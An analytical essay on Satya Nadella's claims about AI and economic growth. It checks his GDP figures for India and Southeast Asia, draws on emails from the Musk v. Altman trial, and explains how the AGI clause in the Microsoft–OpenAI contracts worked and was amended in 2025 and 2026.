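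*Microsoft’s Satya Nadella sets record straight on AI in Biden summit* (Liedtke and Ortutay, 2023) reports that Nadella compared AI with the PC, the internet and the smartphone in November 2023. Two months later at Davos, Schwab asked him whether AI would disappoint economically as the internet had. Nadella replied that phones had mostly changed what people consumed, while AI, like the PC, would help them create things. This revision of his earlier comparison was sensible, since productivity growth had been weak in the smartphone years.

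### GDP figures for India and Southeast Asia

In 2024 Nadella began giving figures for AI's economic value to particular countries. In Mumbai on February 7 he said AI would add $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025. Rediff's *India-US AI Regulation Cooperation* reports that he credited the figure to India's IT ministry. It matches a study by Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body, which India's IT minister had released in August 2020, as The Hindu reported. The study estimated the combined gain from data and AI at $450 billion to $500 billion. Rediff (2020) puts this at about 10% of the $5 trillion economy the government was aiming for.

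The forecast was therefore more than two years older than ChatGPT, covered more than AI, and gave a total rather than a growth rate. It was easy to misreport, and *India’s $500 billion AI GDP by 2025* (D'Cruze, 2024) gives $500 billion as the expected size of India's whole economy, which was already several times larger than that.

In the same speech, Nadella said Britain had spent 10% of its GDP on railways at the height of the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians usually put the peak nearer 7%, in the late 1840s. He also said that how intensely a country deploys a new general-purpose technology affects its prospects, which is the formula from *Hit Refresh*. He was recommending bold investment to India, but when Patel brought up the same railways a year later, he would not apply that approach to his own budget.

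Nadella told an audience in Jakarta on April 30 that AI would be "the next major bend in the curve of GDP growth" and would bring the region "10%-12% extra growth", according to *Satya Nadella says Microsoft will pump $1.7bn into Indonesia for AI* (Gao, Rai and Asmara, 2024). He almost certainly didn't mean a yearly rate, which would have exceeded the global growth he set as a benchmark in February 2025. Microsoft (2024) credited that day's forecast of nearly $1 trillion for Southeast Asia by 2030 to the consulting firm Kearney. The underlying study appears to be one by Kearney and the Singaporean investor EDBI. EDBI (2020) describes a 10 to 18% increase in the region's GDP by 2030. Spread over the decade, a 12% increase is about 1.1 points of growth a year.

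The next day, in Bangkok, he said AI could bring Thailand "double-digit growth of over US$100bil", as quoted in The Star's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella adds AI for Thailand on South-East Asia tour* (2024). Thailand's economy was a little over $500 billion, so a gain of that size in a single year would have meant growth of about 20%. DigiTimes gives Kearney's figure for Thailand as $117 billion by 2030, which is again a cumulative total. In both cities, Nadella called a cumulative gain "growth", which made AI's economic effect sound up to ten times as large as the study implied.

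By May 2024, Nadella had a second growth formula. He told Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI*, that "the new formula of economic growth" was more renewable power, a better grid and better computing. This version dropped education and innovation, which were in his 2017 formula, leaving the computing Microsoft sells and the electricity its data centers need. In Kuala Lumpur that month, Kahn reported, he told executives that governments wanting Microsoft's investment should fund green power and upgrade their grids.

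### Was there an earlier threshold?

At Davos in January 2024, Nadella told Schwab that AI should get the world back to growth of 2 to 3% a year after inflation. "I think to me that's the bar", he said, according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

His target was very low, since the world economy was already meeting it without much help from AI. He had just said that the world had no economic growth after inflation and that the developed world might be shrinking, and he made roughly the same mistake with Patel a year later. The target makes more sense for rich countries alone, where a steady 3% would have been a clear improvement, but even that is well short of the growth test.

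Three weeks later, in Mumbai, he came closest to using growth as the measure of a technology. D'Cruze and Outlook India's *Microsoft To Provide 2 Million People In India With AI Skilling Opportunities* (2024) both quote him as saying that "you can only talk about tech as a real thing" if it affects an economy's overall growth. This is a fairly strict condition, but it covers technology in general, and he gave no growth rate. He was also urging Indian executives to buy AI, not telling AI companies to stop boasting.

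Nadella also had a business reason to care about growth. He told Kahn that Microsoft's "license to operate" in a country depended partly on creating economic surplus there, and asked why anyone in Asia would grant one otherwise. He applied the same argument to data centers at Madrona in 2025, when he spoke about "social permission" for AI spending.

Nadella doesn't mention AGI in any of these remarks. In Malaysia, during the tour, a local chief executive asked him what AGI might mean for humanity, and Kahn watched him deflect the question. He had been talking about GDP all week and could easily have answered that growth would show when AGI had arrived. There is no known statement from before February 2025 in which he makes growth a condition of AGI or uses 10% growth as a benchmark for AI, though he speaks in public so often that one may exist.

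## Private emails and the OpenAI contracts

Nadella made his public remarks to customers, investors and governments, but a lawsuit has also revealed some of his emails to colleagues. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and Nadella testified on May 11.

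### Emails before the first investment

Microsoft won OpenAI's cloud business from Amazon in 2016 with what Altman called a donation of $50 million in computing over three years. In August 2017, Altman asked for far more computing to train AI to play Dota 2. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. The public copy of the email omits his estimate. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google. This fits poorly with Nadella's recollection in the Madrona talk that the two companies' work together began with Dota 2.

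In January 2018 Nadella asked his executives about the discount OpenAI was getting on Azure. He wrote that he couldn't tell "what research they are doing" or how it could help Microsoft get ahead. He added that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was close to big AGI breakthroughs (TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI’s founding* (2026)).

Nadella passed on Musk's claim without endorsing or disputing it, and he wanted to know whether the research was useful to Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, expressed clearer doubt about AGI. He told colleagues that on a visit the year before he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI", according to the emails that GeekWire read. A year-old visit was limited evidence, and OpenAI had not yet published its first GPT model.

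Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was more concerned with the terms. He complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips that train AI), but worried that the company might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure. He wasn't sure that keeping OpenAI's goodwill was worth the price. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, had proposed that the two companies work on "extending human intellect with AI — versus beating humans", but had sensed little interest. His proposal is very close to the copilot framing, though the wording comes from him rather than Nadella.

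By 2019 Nadella wanted to invest in OpenAI, and the emails suggest that competition with Google motivated him more than AGI did. That June, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the message to his finance chief, Amy Hood, as a "very good email that explains why I want us to do this". He said in a deposition that Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but that he and Scott had backed OpenAI because they thought its work on language models was more promising than the alternatives. In the July 2019 press release, Altman said AGI would be the most important technological development in human history.

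### The IBM email and Nadella's testimony

In April 2022, while Microsoft was discussing a further $10 billion investment in OpenAI, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981 with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, and much of the profit in PCs later went to Microsoft. GeekWire reported that in court he called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He said Microsoft was also "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

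Nadella's email about Microsoft becoming the next IBM is better evidence of what he thought of OpenAI's technology than of why Microsoft invested. He wrote it seven months before ChatGPT came out, and the comparison with IBM makes sense only if he thought OpenAI's models might become the platform on which other software depends, which he could think without believing in AGI. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* concludes that the investment was a bet on survival and had nothing to do with OpenAI's mission, but that is too much to conclude from one email about strategy, which Musk's lawyer chose to show a jury.

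The jury also saw a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the board a figure of $92 billion for the return on $13 billion of investment in OpenAI, about seven times the money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls this a target. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarizes reporting by the technology news site The Information, gives the same figure as the most Microsoft was entitled to, so it was probably a ceiling rather than a forecast. Nadella confirmed the numbers, said the return could just as easily have been zero, and told the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

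These documents are better evidence of Nadella's worries than his interviews are, because he wrote them before he knew how things would turn out and did not write them for the public. But Musk's side selected the exhibits that GeekWire read and needed to show a commercial motive, so we should expect them to include emails about money and rivals. GeekWire's account contains nothing from Nadella about GDP, but this is weak evidence that he never wrote about it, because Musk's lawyers had no use for such an email. Nadella's testimony has the opposite bias, because Microsoft was a defendant.

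The judge also restricted questions about OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, which happened after Musk sued (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The trial is therefore least informative about the months when Nadella was proposing the growth test and Microsoft was renegotiating the AGI clause.

### How the AGI clause worked

The 36-page contract from 2019, which became a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026)). The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's charter. The definition leaves many questions open, including whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or the wages paid for them, and whether physical work counts.

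OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide when AGI had arrived. Fortune (2024) reported, nine months before the growth test, that such a system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP (intellectual property) here mainly means the models and the methods for making them. Under that wording, Microsoft would have kept the older models, but they would have been worth much less once OpenAI had something far better to sell. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a harsher version, in which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

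According to The Decoder, the clause was meant to stop a single profit-driven company from ending up with a technology that could change the world. The Wall Street Journal reported that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. A declaration of AGI could therefore have left Microsoft without OpenAI's best system while it was still forbidden to build a rival. Windows Central, citing the Journal, reported that some Microsoft executives had doubts about the clause, but the company was behind in AI and accepted it.

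The 2023 investment agreement added a second definition, "sufficient AGI". The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would meet it only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's board would judge whether the systems could earn that much, even if they hadn't yet done so. But Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, so by 2023 it had at least a partial check on the board.

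According to a footnote in Smith's memo, the $92 billion would also grow by 20% a year from 2025. If the definition of AGI followed Microsoft's maximum return, four such increases would have raised Microsoft's part of the threshold to about $191 billion, and the definition would have become harder to meet each year for reasons unrelated to AI.

One report suggests that the clause mattered less than this. The Decoder noted that a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That is hard to reconcile with Piedmont Exedra's account of the trial, which says the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. It is also hard to see why Microsoft would have fought the clause in 2025 if it had so little to lose.

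### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would give up its capped-profit structure, which limited what investors could earn. It needed Microsoft's consent, and it could lose up to $10 billion if it did not complete the conversion by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft used this leverage to try to end the AGI clause. The two sides discussed a compromise that would replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher and even vaguer standard.

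Under Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement of October 28, 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. OpenAI (2025) did not say who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would need. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI. But verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, and it could cut short Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

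In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a Microsoft blog post that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On April 27, they amended the agreement again. In a text they both published, they said OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion.

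| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No mention |
| Microsoft's license to models | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Same share, until the panel verifies AGI | Same share through 2030, with a cap |
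| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Reportedly barred until 2030 | Allowed | No mention |

Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, both take the April wording to mean that the clause no longer applies. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* is more cautious and calls the phrase about technology progress an "apparent reference" to the clause. The caution is reasonable, since the announcement never mentions AGI and doesn't say what happened to the panel or to the rule on research methods. But the license and the payments, which accounted for most of the money, no longer depend on AGI.

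### A company's profit and an economy's growth

The profit definition and the growth test both measure AI in money, but they measure different things on very different scales. The $100 billion in profit was a total for OpenAI's early investors over the life of the deal. Microsoft earned about that much in its 2025 financial year alone, largely from software that isn't considered AGI. Growth of 10% would add about $11 trillion to world output in one year, over a hundred times the $100 billion figure.

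Profit can also rise without economic growth. If OpenAI took $100 billion in profits from Google by selling a slightly better version of the same service, its investors would have their money, but world output would barely change. Output could also grow very fast without any developer coming close to $100 billion in profit. If five companies built equally capable systems and competition pushed prices down to near running costs, customers would get most of the benefit. Nadella expected something like this in February 2025, when he said the winners would be the industries that use AI.

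The profit figure makes more sense as a rule for paying investors than as a definition of intelligence. It marks the point at which investors could have received everything OpenAI promised them, after which the nonprofit could keep the technology for other purposes. It also depends on a forecast of what a system could earn. The growth test doesn't need a forecast, but it can be applied only after firms have adopted the technology, which might be many years after a system met the 2019 definition in a laboratory.

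### Did the contract shape Nadella's view?

When Nadella told Patel that "self-claiming" AGI was "benchmark hacking", OpenAI's restructuring plan was less than two months old and the AGI clause was still in force. Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI declared AGI, and it reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely (Fortune (2025)). The worry had some basis, since Windows Central, citing The Information, reported later in 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the strength of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Nadella's remark stunned some OpenAI officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism summarized.

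The commercial explanation fits the timing well. In 2023, when a declaration of AGI seemed remote, Nadella told Levy that "all bets are off" if AGI arrived and left open who would decide. By 2025 OpenAI was talking as though AGI was near, and he had become scornful. Microsoft's interest also explains why he might have liked a very high bar for AGI, since waiting for 10% growth would have let Microsoft keep its rights for a long time.

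The contract doesn't explain as well why he chose growth as the measure. Microsoft could protect itself by insisting that someone other than OpenAI verify any claim to have reached AGI, and it did so in October 2025. Nadella had also been talking about technology and economic growth since before the 2019 contract. That interest explains where the measure came from, but not why he used it against AGI declarations in early 2025. The two explanations are compatible, since the contract gave him a reason to attack self-declared AGI and growth was an alternative he already had.

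His later remarks are some evidence that the clause was not his only motive. After April 2026 Microsoft had much less to fear from a declaration of AGI, so he could have dropped the subject. Yet in June, at Hard Fork Live, he was still complaining about companies that boast of their models while the economy grows at 2%. He may have continued, however, because he had already committed himself in public and Microsoft was competing with several of those companies.

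The January 2018 emails only modestly support Nadella's side. They predate the clause by 18 months, so the clause can't have caused any doubts he had then. But he was deciding whether to keep subsidizing a customer, which is also a commercial question, and he said nothing about what AGI means or who should declare it.

The November 2023 crisis may be a better reply. OpenAI's board, which had the power to declare AGI, fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Nadella testified that this was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", and that he could not get clear answers about the decision. After that, he had reason to want someone else to decide whether AGI had been reached, even if no money had depended on the decision, though he didn't draw that connection in the testimony Courthouse News reported.

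Nadella's objection still has merit. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, which is a good reason not to let it be the only judge. Microsoft also had a stake in the outcome, so Nadella was a poor choice to set the test, but his test was growth, which is measured by statistical agencies that neither company controls.
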